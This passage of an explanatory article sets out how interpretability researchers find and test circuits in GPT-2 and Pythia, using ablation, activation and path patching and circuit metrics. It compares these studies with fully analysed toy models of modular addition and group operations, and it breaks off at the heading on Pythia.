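# Circuit analysis of language in GPT-2 and Pythia, compared with toy models

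## What is a circuit in a language model, and how is one tested?

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text will continue. Given the text so far, it scores every word or piece of a word in its vocabulary as a candidate for what comes next. Training sets the network's millions or billions of weights. Because nobody chooses them by hand, a finished model comes with no explanation of how it works. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the parts of a trained network do. Many of their findings describe circuits. A circuit is a small set of a network's parts that together produce one behaviour, such as picking the right verb or name.

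Much of this work on language uses two families of models, GPT-2 and Pythia. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, comes in several sizes, and the smallest, GPT-2 small, has twelve layers. Pythia's developers also published copies of its models saved at many points during training. Both families learned by predicting ordinary text, unlike toy models, which are small networks that researchers train or build by hand for one artificial task whose rule they know in advance.

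Subject-verb agreement in English can illustrate what a circuit is and how one is tested. A competent model should prefer "is" after "The key to the cabinet" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". The nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular in both, so the model can't use it to choose the verb. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) uses sentences of this form to study Pythia.

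### One sentence through a transformer

GPT-2 and Pythia are both transformers, a design that handles text as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "The key to the cabinet" makes five. For each token the model looks up a vector, a list of numbers (2,048 of them in pythia-1b, the Pythia model with about a billion weights). This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its results back in:

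stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own, and whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer adds something that cancels it. A part in layer 2 can therefore pass information directly to a part in layer 9.

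Attention heads move information from earlier token positions to later ones. GPT-2 small has twelve in each layer, 144 in all. Each head settles two separate matters. Its query-key matrix, W_QK, decides where the head looks: it compares the vector at the current position with the vector at every position up to that point, and a function called the softmax turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one. Its output-value matrix, W_OV, decides what the head picks up there and writes into the stream at the current position. (The "key" in "query-key" has nothing to do with the key to the cabinet.) If A(i, j) is the weight that position i gives to position j, and x(j) is the vector at position j, then

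head output at position i = sum over j of A(i, j) · W_OV x(j)

A head that helps predict the verb must attend from "cabinet" back to "key" and copy the information that the noun is singular. It doesn't need the information that a key is a small metal object. Elhage and colleagues did not see such heads in the tiny models their paper analyzes, but in slightly larger models they often observed heads that copy a mixture of gender, plurality and tense from nearby words.

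The other half of a layer, the MLP, works on each position separately. It consists of neurons, 8,192 per layer in pythia-1b. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and applies a function that maps most negative values to nearly zero. It then adds its own fixed vector to the stream, scaled by the result.

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream at the final position into a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and another softmax converts the logits into probabilities. The model predicts the next word only from the stream at "cabinet", but the two example sentences differ only at the second token. Neurons cannot move information between positions, so at least one attention head must carry that difference forward. Yao and colleagues list three steps that any circuit for this task must perform: register the subject's number, move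 it to the position of the prediction, and favour the matching verb form.

### What counts as a circuit

Most later work has adopted the definition of a circuit in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The paper treats a model as a graph whose nodes are the terms in its computation and whose edges are the interactions between those terms. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. The circuit the paper describes consists of attention heads in GPT-2 small that complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

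The definition does not specify what the nodes are. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes one common choice for GPT-2 small, where the nodes are its 144 heads and 12 whole MLP layers. A finer graph treats the same head at two token positions as two nodes, or makes every neuron a node. Edges can join nodes in distant layers, because all nodes read from and write to the shared residual stream. Neel Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* calls "circuit" a "fairly fuzzy and poorly defined term". Because the term is so loose, counting nodes is not a useful way to compare the size of a circuit of twenty heads with that of a circuit of twenty neurons.

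Neurons are also awkward nodes because many respond to several unrelated things. Rai and colleagues give the example of one neuron that fires both for French text and for Base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, in which a model represents more features (properties of the input, such as "this noun is plural") than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction that runs across many neurons. These directions interfere with one another, but the interference is tolerable because only a few features are active on any one input. Silencing a neuron that responds to plural subjects may therefore also disturb something unrelated to grammar.

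A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the packing. It is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite the first one's activations (the numbers that its parts produce on a given input) as a few active features out of a long list. With h for the original activation vector, f for the list of features and ĥ for the reconstruction:

f = g(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₁

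The function g is a simple non-linear function, such as one that sets negative values to zero. Training adjusts the W matrices and b vectors to reduce the loss. The first term of the loss penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises the total activity in f, and λ sets the balance between them. Without the second term, the autoencoder could copy its input, since f is longer than h. The resulting features are usually easier for people to interpret than neurons are, and they can serve as the nodes of a circuit. However, a good reconstruction does not prove that the model itself computes with those features.

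### Measuring a preference

Two sentences that differ only in the feature under study form a minimal pair. "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet" are both in English, both mention a cabinet and both need a verb next, so any difference in what the model computes must come from the one changed word.

The usual measure is the logit difference, the score of the right answer minus the score of the wrong one. For the singular sentence, that is logit("is") − logit("are"). The difference in log-probabilities is the same number, because the softmax divides both candidates by the same total, which cancels. The "agreement gap" that Yao and colleagues report is this difference averaged over many pairs.

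The logit difference between "is" and "are" has advantages over the probability of "is". Heimersheim and Nanda point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) that parts of a transformer add to the logits, while probability responds to the logits exponentially. A part that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability. The logit difference also ignores parts that raise "is" and "are" equally, which is useful for studying grammatical number rather than whether a verb comes next. Zhang and Nanda also recommend it in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), partly because it can detect parts that make the right answer less likely.

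The logit difference can improve, though, even when nothing has restored the right answer. If a model scores the wrong verb much higher than the right one, any crude damage that flattens its predictions will narrow that gap. Heimersheim and Nanda advise also looking at the two verbs' scores separately.

### Breaking and swapping parts

If a researcher suspects that one attention head carries the subject's number to "cabinet", the simplest test is ablation. The researcher replaces the head's output during a run, lets everything after it compute as usual, and checks whether the preference for "is" remains.

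One way to ablate a head is to replace its output with zero. Wang and colleagues tried this and got noisy results, perhaps because zero is an arbitrary value and later parts of the model may rely on the head's average output as a constant. Mean ablation instead replaces the output with the head's average over a reference set of sentences. If half the reference sentences have singular subjects and half have plural ones, the average doesn't indicate either number but keeps whatever all the outputs have in common. The choice of set matters a good deal, because an average over singular subjects alone would still carry "singular", the information the ablation was meant to remove. The average can also be unlike any output the head actually produces. Rai and colleagues illustrate this with outputs spread evenly around a circle, whose mean lies at the centre.

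Resample ablation replaces a head's output with its actual output on another input, such as "The keys to the cabinet", so the value is realistic. The replacement also carries specific wrong information, which makes this a harsher test than using an average.

Resample ablation is one use of activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another. The researcher runs the model on the first sentence and saves its activations, then runs it on the second sentence with one activation replaced by its saved counterpart, and measures how much the output changes. The researcher repeats this for every head, layer or position of interest.

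A sweep over the residual stream identifies the layers where information about the subject's number moves from "keys" to "cabinet". Right after the lookup of token vectors, the two runs differ only at the subject, so copying the stream at "keys" into the singular run reproduces the plural run exactly, while copying the stream at "cabinet" changes nothing. After the last layer the reverse is true, so the information must move somewhere in between.

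The direction of copying also matters. Noising copies an activation from the plural ("corrupted") sentence into the run on the singular ("clean") one, to find which patches destroy the preference for "is". Denoising copies a clean activation into the corrupted run, to find which patches restore that preference. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two methods are not symmetric. If a neuron favours "is" only when two heads both signal "singular", noising either head turns the neuron off, so noising identifies both. Denoising just one has no effect, because the other still signals "plural". If either head alone is enough, noising one has no effect, but denoising either one restores the preference for "is". Models do contain redundant heads like these, and a researcher who only noises one head at a time can miss them.

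In a symmetric pair such as "key" and "keys", either sentence can be labeled the clean one. Copying an activation from the plural run into the singular run is noising if the target answer is "is" and denoising if it is "are".

Patching finds only the parts of the model that behave differently on the two sentences. Some parts must predict that a verb comes next, but patching misses them because they do the same thing in both runs. A different pair of sentences would reveal other parts. Comparing "The key to the cabinet" with "The key to the cabinets", for example, would pick out those that respond to whether the distracting noun is singular or plural.

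### Following one connection

Patching a head changes what every later part receives from it, so the result doesn't show which route the effect takes. A head may affect the verb through a second head, or directly while the second head only amplifies its signal, and ordinary patching gives the same result in both cases. Path patching separates them by passing the altered value along chosen connections only. Rai and colleagues illustrate the difference in GPT-2 with a "key" and "keys" prompt. Patching an attention layer as a node sends its plural output to everything downstream, whereas patching the edge from that layer to the next MLP changes only what that MLP receives, and all other parts still get the singular output.

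Wang and colleagues, who introduced the technique under this name, carry it out in four runs. To test the link from head T to a later head L in the example, they would proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on the singular sentence and save all activations.
2. Do the same with the plural sentence.
3. Run the singular sentence again with T's output taken from the plural run and every other attention head frozen at its singular value. Record what would now arrive at L.
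4. Run the singular sentence a last time, changing only what L receives to the recorded value, and let everything after L compute normally.

The fall in logit difference on the fourth run measures the link from T to L. Freezing the other heads blocks indirect effects through a third head. The MLPs are not frozen, so an effect that passes from T through an MLP to L still counts as direct. Yao and colleagues use a related method for single neurons. They intervene on a neuron, then repeat the intervention while holding one head's input fixed, and attribute the part of the effect that disappears to that head.

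### Scoring one part

Yao and colleagues turn ablation and swapping into percentages. Write G for the mean of logit("is") − logit("are"), with G_sing for singular sentences and G_plur for plural ones. In a model that gets agreement right, the first is positive and the second negative. Then

necessity = (G_sing − G_ablated) / G_sing

sufficiency = (G_sing − G_swapped) / (G_sing − G_plur)

G_ablated is the value on singular sentences after mean ablation of the part, and G_swapped is the value after replacing the part's output with its output on the plural partner. Necessity is the share of the preference that disappears when the part is ablated. Sufficiency is the effect of swapping the part as a percentage of the effect of swapping the noun itself, so at 100 per cent both swaps change the verb preference by the same amount.

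Suppose G_sing is 4 and G_plur is −4. Ablating head T leaves a difference of 2, so its necessity is (4 − 2)/4, or 50 per cent. Swapping T's output brings the difference to −2, so its sufficiency is (4 + 2)/8, or 75 per cent. If every part of the model added its own share independently, and the singular and plural shares were equal and opposite, both percentages would be 50. Removing T lowers the difference by 2, so reversing its share would lower it by 4, to 0, giving a sufficiency of 4/8. The mismatch suggests that something else in the model reacts to T's output. Perhaps a second head, B, supplies the grammatical number when T's output is neutral but not when it is clearly plural.

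### Scoring a whole circuit

Wang and colleagues set three criteria for circuits. Let F(M) be the model's mean logit difference (the right answer's logit minus the wrong answer's) over a test set. Let F(C) be the same mean when only the circuit computes normally and mean ablation replaces everything outside it. The sign ∖ means "without".

In the same example, the candidate circuit C consists of some neurons at the subject, head T, and some neurons at "cabinet" that favour the matching verb. The test set is half singular and half plural, and all values are again invented.

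| What computes normally | Mean logit difference |
|---|---|
| Whole model, F(M) | 4.0 |
| Whole model without T | 2.0 |
| Circuit C, F(C) | 3.6 |
| Circuit C without T | 0 |
| C with head B added | 3.6 |
| C with B added, without T | 1.8 |

Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit's performance matches the model's, using |F(M) − F(C)|. Here the difference is 0.4, so the circuit recovers 90 per cent of the model's performance. Some later work subtracts a baseline first. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅)), where F(∅) is the score with every node ablated. F(∅) is zero on this balanced test set because a model with no information about the subject gives the same answer to both sentences of a pair, so its scores on the two cancel out. This formula therefore also gives 90 per cent.

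Ninety per cent looks good, but the circuit is missing a head. Completeness is the test that exposes this. For every set K of parts in the circuit,

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

should be small, so that circuit and model stay alike when both lose the same parts. Take K to be T alone. The circuit drops to 0, the model only to 2, and the gap of 2 is half the model's whole score. Something outside the circuit can do T's work. With B added, the same test gives |1.8 − 2.0|, or 0.2.

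Running the test on every K is impractical, because a circuit of twenty parts already has more than a million subsets. Wang and colleagues instead sampled subsets at random, removed whole groups of similar heads at once, and used a greedy search to build up the most damaging K one node at a time. The greedy search is the hardest of the three to pass, so random removals alone are a weak test of a circuit.

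Minimality guards against padding. For each part v in the circuit there should be some set K of other parts for which

|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

is large. The freedom to choose K matters for spare parts. In the enlarged circuit, removing B by itself changes nothing (3.6 either way). Once T is gone, removing B takes the score from 1.8 to 0, and B has earned its place. Passing this test shows that every part can make a difference. It does not show that no smaller circuit would do, and Heimersheim and Nanda note that circuit studies typically make no such claim.

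Yao and colleagues prefer sufficiency to faithfulness because "everything outside the circuit" is hard to define when the candidate is a single head. Other studies use the same terms for different measurements. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* tests completeness by ablating the circuit and checking that performance falls as far as it would with everything ablated, which is close to what Yao and colleagues call necessity. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) measures faithfulness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which captures how far the circuit's full set of next-token probabilities differs from the model's, and minimality by the share of the model's edges that the circuit uses.

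Some heads consistently lower the score of the right answer, so a circuit that leaves them out can do better than the model it is supposed to explain. A simple ratio of the circuit's performance to the model's can then exceed 100 per cent, or hide the loss of a helpful head because a harmful one is also missing. The divergence avoids both problems by counting any departure from the model as an error, but it also counts differences that have nothing to do with the task.

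Faithfulness scores also depend on the method of ablation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) rescored Wang and colleagues' circuit and obtained lower faithfulness with resample ablation than with mean ablation. The difference was statistically significant for node ablation but not for edge ablation. Two circuits may therefore both score 90 per cent on quite different tests.

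## What can a toy model show that a pretrained model cannot?

Researchers can sometimes write a formula for what a toy model computes, then check it on every input the model can receive. The best-known example is modular addition, where the answer is the remainder after dividing a + b by a fixed number p. With p = 12, as on a clock, 8 + 6 = 2.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. Its input is three tokens (a, b and an equals sign), and it gives its answer at the equals sign. It has four attention heads, 512 MLP neurons and a residual stream with 128 dimensions. Each number from 0 to 112 is a separate token with its own vector, so nothing in the input indicates that 57 is one more than 56. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. The researchers trained the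 network on 30 per cent of them, and its accuracy on the rest eventually came close to 100 per cent.

### Adding by rotation

The trained network places the numbers around circles. On the simplest circle, each number sits 1/p of a turn after the one before it, so adding two numbers means adding their angles, and a sum that passes a full turn wraps around by itself. On other circles, consecutive numbers are k/p of a turn apart, where k is the circle's frequency. With w_k = 2πk/p, the network does the following at each frequency it uses:

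1. The token vectors supply the sines and cosines of two angles, α = w_k·a and β = w_k·b.
2. The attention heads and MLP neurons combine them into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:

   cos(α + β) = cos α · cos β − sin α · sin β

   sin(α + β) = sin α · cos β + cos α · sin β

3. The output weights compare that angle with γ = w_k·c, the angle of each candidate answer c:

   cos(α + β − γ) = cos(α + β) · cos γ + sin(α + β) · sin γ

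Since α + β − γ is the same as w_k(a+b−c), the logit of c is, apart from a multiplier for each frequency,

score(c) = sum over k of cos(w_k(a+b−c))

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at an angle of zero, so every frequency gives its top score to the right answer.

With p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4, the right answer is 2. At k = 1, the cosine and sine for 5 are −0.223 and −0.975, and those for 4 are −0.901 and −0.434. Step 2 gives a cosine of 0.200 − 0.423 = −0.223 and a sine of 0.878 + 0.097 = 0.975, which is the position of 2 on the circle. Step 3 produces these scores:

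| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

One frequency is enough to identify 2, but the margin over the runners-up, 1 and 3, is only about 0.38. Adding the second frequency raises the margin to about 1.60, because the numbers nearest to 2 are 1 and 3 on the first circle but 5 and 6 on the second.

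With 113 numbers on a circle, the margin from a single frequency shrinks to about 0.0015, so the extra frequencies matter much more. The network uses five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14, almost as much as the right answer, but −0.99 at frequency 35.

### How the researchers checked the formula

Nanda and colleagues offer four lines of evidence. They began by looking for periodic patterns in the weights and activations. Using a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, they found that the token vectors contain only six of the 56 possible frequencies in sizeable amounts. Later parts of the network make significant use of five of those six.

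They then examined the matrix of weights that turns neuron activations into logits. Ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, reproduce this matrix with an error below 0.55 per cent of its size. The activations along those directions should follow the sine or cosine of w_k(a+b), and these functions explain 93.2 to 98.2 per cent of the variance in those activations. The complete formula explains 95 per cent of the variance in the logits.

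The third line of evidence is that, for 433 of the 512 neurons, sines, cosines and their products at a single frequency explain more than 85 per cent of the neuron's variance. The weights leading out of each of these neurons carry the same frequency as the neuron itself.

These three lines of evidence measure fit, and a close fit does not prove that the network relies on the thing that fits. The fourth therefore uses ablation, which means removing parts of the computation and measuring the change in loss, the error score that training reduces. The intact network's loss was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised it significantly, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70 per cent. Keeping only the ten directions in the neuron activations halved the loss, and removing only those ten raised it to 5.27, worse than guessing at random.

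The improvements suggest that whatever the formula leaves out is mostly noise, and the researchers could test all the pairs in the toy model. This is harder to conclude about the parts outside a circuit on a language task, because they might do something useful on sentences that nobody tested.

### Sudden success after memorisation

The network took time to learn the formula. It soon answered every training pair correctly but still failed on the others, and its test accuracy jumped only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

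Knowing the formula let Nanda and colleagues follow the network's progress during the delay with two measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the logits, so it falls as the network learns the formula. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those five frequencies are removed. It stays low as long as the network relies on memorised answers, which are spread thinly over all frequencies.

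The network memorised answers for the first 1,400 passes. Between 1,400 and 9,400, it gradually shifted from those answers to the formula. Excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, but the ordinary training and test losses hardly moved. During this period, the remaining memorisation spoiled the network's answers to new pairs. Test loss dropped suddenly between 9,400 and 14,000, as that memorisation disappeared.

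Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights during training. The formula fits the training pairs with smaller weights than memorisation requires, so the penalty favours it. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularisation (a constraint that discourages needlessly complicated solutions). With enough training data, the delay disappeared. However, computing restricted and excluded loss requires knowing which frequencies the finished network uses, and the researchers had no general way to predict when the jump would come.

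The paper also did not explain why training settles on one set of frequencies rather than another. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) answer this for a simpler network with no attention. In their network, each neuron starts with a random mixture of all frequencies. They prove that, during training, the frequency with the largest starting strength and the best-aligned input and output waves grows exponentially faster than the rest. The starting weights therefore largely determine which frequencies the network learns. Each neuron's output also contains unwanted terms, but these cancel in the sum because the neurons that share a frequency have evenly spread phases (the starting points of their waves).

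*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) argues that earlier work has not fully explained why training produces waves. Waves can solve the task, but the paper points out that this does not mean training must find them.

### The Clock and the Pizza

A complete account of one network does not show whether other networks solve the task the same way. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two kinds of one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, like the network of Nanda and colleagues. The other had constant attention weights, so its heads could only add the two numbers' vectors.

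The difference matters because step 2 of the formula multiplies a term that depends on a by a term that depends on b. Ordinary attention can do this but constant attention cannot, because in ordinary attention the weight a head gives to one token depends on the other tokens and multiplies the information from that token. Zhong and colleagues found that the network with ordinary attention adds angles as described above, a method they call the Clock, while the network with constant attention uses a method they call the Pizza.

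The Pizza takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the lines for different sums divide the disc into slices. The network finds the answer by working out which slice the midpoint is in. This gives the score

|cos(w_k(a−b)/2)| · cos(w_k(a+b−c))

which is the Clock's score multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre. The further apart the two numbers are on the circle, the closer their midpoint is to the centre, where the slices are narrow. In the example with p = 7, the Clock's margin at k = 1 is 0.38 for both 5 + 4 and 6 + 3. The Pizza's is 0.34 for 5 + 4 but only 0.08 for 6 + 3.

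Zhong and colleagues tested for this dependence on a − b with a score they call distance irrelevance, which is near 0 when the right answer's logit depends mainly on a − b and near 1 when it doesn't. The constant-attention network scored 0.17 and the ordinary one 0.85. When they isolated single circles in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in its logits, and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. One circle gave 32.8 per cent accuracy and three gave 91.4 per cent, so the circles compensate for each other's weaknesses.

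The researchers varied the network's width and attention strength and saw sharp switches between the two methods. They also found networks that ran several imperfect Pizzas side by side, and others that did not arrange the numbers in circles. No one could have predicted this variety from Nanda and colleagues' network alone.

### Other operations, and a disagreement

Modular addition belongs to a large family of tasks based on groups. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them, where the rule meets a few conditions, including that every combination can be undone. For example, the 120 ways of shuffling five objects form a group, in which one shuffle followed by another is again a shuffle.

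Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, used this family to test universality, the hypothesis that networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. Their proposed algorithm generalises the rotations. It assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each element a, chosen so that ρ(a)ρ(b) is the matrix for a combined with b. The score of c is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the element that undoes c. This score is largest when c is the right answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w_k(a+b−c)), which is the earlier formula.

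Chughtai and colleagues trained networks on seven mathematical groups, with four random starting points (seeds) for each group. All the networks fitted the proposed algorithm. But the algorithm can use any of several families of matrices for a given group, and the families the networks used varied from seed to seed. In 50 runs on shuffles of five objects, even the number of families varied. They concluded that networks share a general method but not specific circuits, so studying a single network is not enough.

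Even the general method was disputed. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with the same design for shuffles of five and six objects and found a different algorithm. Almost every neuron took only a few distinct values. Each value matched a coset, which here is a set of shuffles that share some property, such as putting object 5 in first place. A typical neuron adds one number that depends on the left shuffle to another that depends on the right one, and the two cancel exactly when the combined shuffle has the property. With 25 such checks, one for each object in each place, a network can identify any shuffle of five objects.

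Chughtai and colleagues had supported their account with the same kinds of evidence as in the modular addition study, including ablations. Those tests could not distinguish between the two explanations, because patterns that depend only on which object is in which place can be written entirely in terms of one of Chughtai and colleagues' matrix families plus a constant. Deleting that family would therefore do the same damage under either account. Stander and colleagues say it is "incredibly difficult" to be confident in one's conclusions even in such a simple setting.

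### One method behind the variants?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Clock, the Pizza and networks without attention follow one template. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. If a whole number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the possibilities to a coset, and only one number in that range belongs to both.

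A prime such as 113 cannot be split up like this, but the network can use approximate cosets instead. On the circle with frequency 14, numbers that differ by 8 are next to each other. A neuron with that frequency responds to a stretch of neighbours, so it narrows the answer only to that stretch. Another frequency arranges the numbers differently and rules out most of the remaining candidates. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of p, and their networks matched this growth.

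They tested the idea on networks of one to four layers with many different training settings. In most cases they could replace the neurons' inputs with simple waves without reducing accuracy. The template applies to many networks but does not specify how a network combines the two numbers, which is where the Clock and the Pizza differ. Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable token vectors learn every possible frequency, but adding either trainable vectors or another layer cuts the number to a handful, and the researchers do not know why.

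In a follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute the distinction between the Clock and the Pizza. They downloaded two of Zhong and colleagues' trained networks, one of each kind, and plotted the inputs to the neurons that share a frequency. In both networks, the points filled a disc, as the Pizza predicts, rather than lying only on its rim, as the Clock predicts. They conclude that the Clock does not arise naturally in practice. However, their evidence is about the neurons' inputs, while Zhong and colleagues' distance scores measure the network's outputs. The two networks' logits still differ, even if their neurons receive inputs arranged in the same way.

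The evidence for the circles themselves is stronger. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven studies that found them, and *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports periodic features and the same trigonometry in an image-generating model that adds numbers shown as pictures.

### What made this depth possible

All of this work depended on knowing the rule in advance. Nanda and colleagues could calculate cos(w_k(a+b)) for any pair of inputs a and b and measure how closely the network's activations followed it, but nobody has a comparable formula for English. Some researchers compile a program into a transformer's weights, so they know the circuit as well as the rule.

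The toy model also had only 12,769 possible input pairs, so a Fourier transform over all of them shows everything the network does, including any unusual cases. A study of subject-verb agreement has to choose from an unlimited number of sentences, and the circuit it finds may depend on that choice.

The networks were also easier to analyse because they had few parts and were trained on only one task. A neuron in a network that only adds is not also used to process French text or computer code. Pretrained models can do arithmetic too, but they learn it from text along with everything else. Nanda and colleagues simplified their network further by leaving out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that GPT-2 has, and their analysis still took a great deal of manual work. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, note that toy models may differ from large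 language models in design details, training objective and data as well as in size.

Finally, the researchers controlled the training. They could change the strength of weight decay, the share of pairs the network saw, or p, and train again. This allowed Nanda and colleagues to learn that grokking requires regularisation, and Chughtai and colleagues to compare 50 seeds. Running the same experiments on GPT-2 small would have meant training it from scratch each time.

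## Why do researchers study GPT-2 and Pythia, and which questions does that open?

Researchers study GPT-2 and Pythia because both models learned from ordinary text and their weights are available. This lets researchers investigate how a network chooses a verb or a name, which a full account of modular addition does not explain. Pythia's makers designed it for this kind of research, but OpenAI did not design GPT-2 for it.

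### Reasons for leaving toy models

Wang and colleagues, who found the circuit in GPT-2 small that completes the sentence about Mary and John, wrote in 2022 that most earlier research either explained simple behaviours in small models or described complicated behaviours in larger ones "with broad strokes". They wanted a detailed account of something a model had learned from ordinary text. They also had practical reasons, since people already rely on language models where mistakes matter, and researchers who know how a model produces its answers should be better at predicting what it will do with unfamiliar input and at correcting its errors.

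As a compromise, Wang and colleagues chose a task that is part of ordinary English but has a short rule for the right answer: of the two names, pick the one that is not the subject of the last clause. They made their sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects instead of collecting real ones. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) call this a toy task in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. But GPT-2 small is not a toy model, since it learned to pick the right name while learning to predict the text of millions of web pages.

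Wang and colleagues compare their approach with the use of model organisms in biology. Biologists study a few species closely, such as the fruit fly, and many of their discoveries apply to other animals. But biologists have a stronger, independent reason to expect shared mechanisms, because fruit flies and humans inherited many of the same genes from a common ancestor. Shared circuits are plausible in language models, which have similar designs and learn from similar text, but researchers still have to check for them in each model. Wang and colleagues briefly examined GPT-2 medium and acknowledged that the leading models of the time were orders of magnitude larger than GPT-2 small.

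Merullo and colleagues address the worry that circuits in small models, or on toy tasks, may not teach us much about neural networks in general, and the common criticism that each circuit explains only its own task. In the worst case, a model would handle every task differently, and the collection of circuits would be no easier to understand than the whole model. Testing this requires a model that can do more than one task. Merullo and colleagues compared the circuit for choosing a name with the circuit for recalling the colour of an object in a list, and found that they share many heads. They used GPT-2 medium because GPT-2 small did poorly on the colour task.

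Linguists have their own reason to prefer pretrained models. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) reviews evidence that these models learn a good deal of grammar just by predicting text. Millière argues that researchers could test ideas about how people acquire language by controlling a model's training data and then intervening on its parts. He calls the evidence so far tentative.

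### The case for staying with toy models

No one has explained a behaviour of GPT-2 as fully as Nanda and colleagues explained modular addition. Wang and colleagues, for example, did not work out what the MLPs contribute to choosing a name, although ablating all the MLPs after the first layer leaves the model unable to do the task.

Toy models are also better for testing methods of analysis, because researchers can compare the results with a known rule. Researchers could not determine from ablation tests how networks combine permutations of five objects, so the same tests are less trustworthy on GPT-2. But a method that works on a small one-task network may still fail on GPT-2, where many features share the same neurons and backup attention heads can hide the effect of an ablation.

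Researchers also stay with GPT-2 and Pythia because training new language models is expensive. In *Pythia* (2023), Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues report that training one model of each of their eight sizes took 136,070 GPU hours, more than half of them for the largest. They estimate that rigorous training with 25 seeds would have cost about 10 million dollars. Toy networks, by contrast, take little compute to retrain.

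Findings from GPT-2, like findings from toy models, may not generalise to other networks. GPT-2 small writes English, so it is closer to a large recent model than a network that only does addition, but it is a small model from 2019 and may still not resemble the large one.

### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained simply to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of Internet text (OpenAI, *Better language models and their implications*, 2019). *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) calls this collection WebText. GPT-2 comes in four sizes, from 124 million to 1.5 billion weights.

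OpenAI at first withheld the largest version of GPT-2 because of concerns about malicious use, and released a much smaller one. It then released the other sizes in stages, which left time between releases to study the risks and benefits (Solaiman, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*). By the end of 2019, it had released the largest version, with 1.5 billion weights, to help people detect text written by GPT-2.

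Anyone can therefore download all four models and change what happens inside them, as ablation and patching require. Neither method is possible when users can reach a model only through a paid service that returns its output, as with GPT-3, GPT-2's successor.

GPT-2 small is also a convenient size. It has only 144 heads, so a researcher can patch each one in turn and then look at the attention patterns of those that matter. Software has made this easier. Wang and colleagues published their code as Easy-Transformer, and Merullo and colleagues cite TransformerLens, a library by Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom that lets researchers read or replace a model's activations with a few lines of code. Later studies can also compare their results with the circuits already published. Merullo and colleagues, for example, started from a description of the name circuit and looked for its parts in a larger model.

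OpenAI did not release WebText, the text GPT-2 was trained on, or any copies of the GPT-2 models from partway through training, so researchers can't count how often "keys are" appeared in the training text or find out when a particular head began to copy names.

### Pythia

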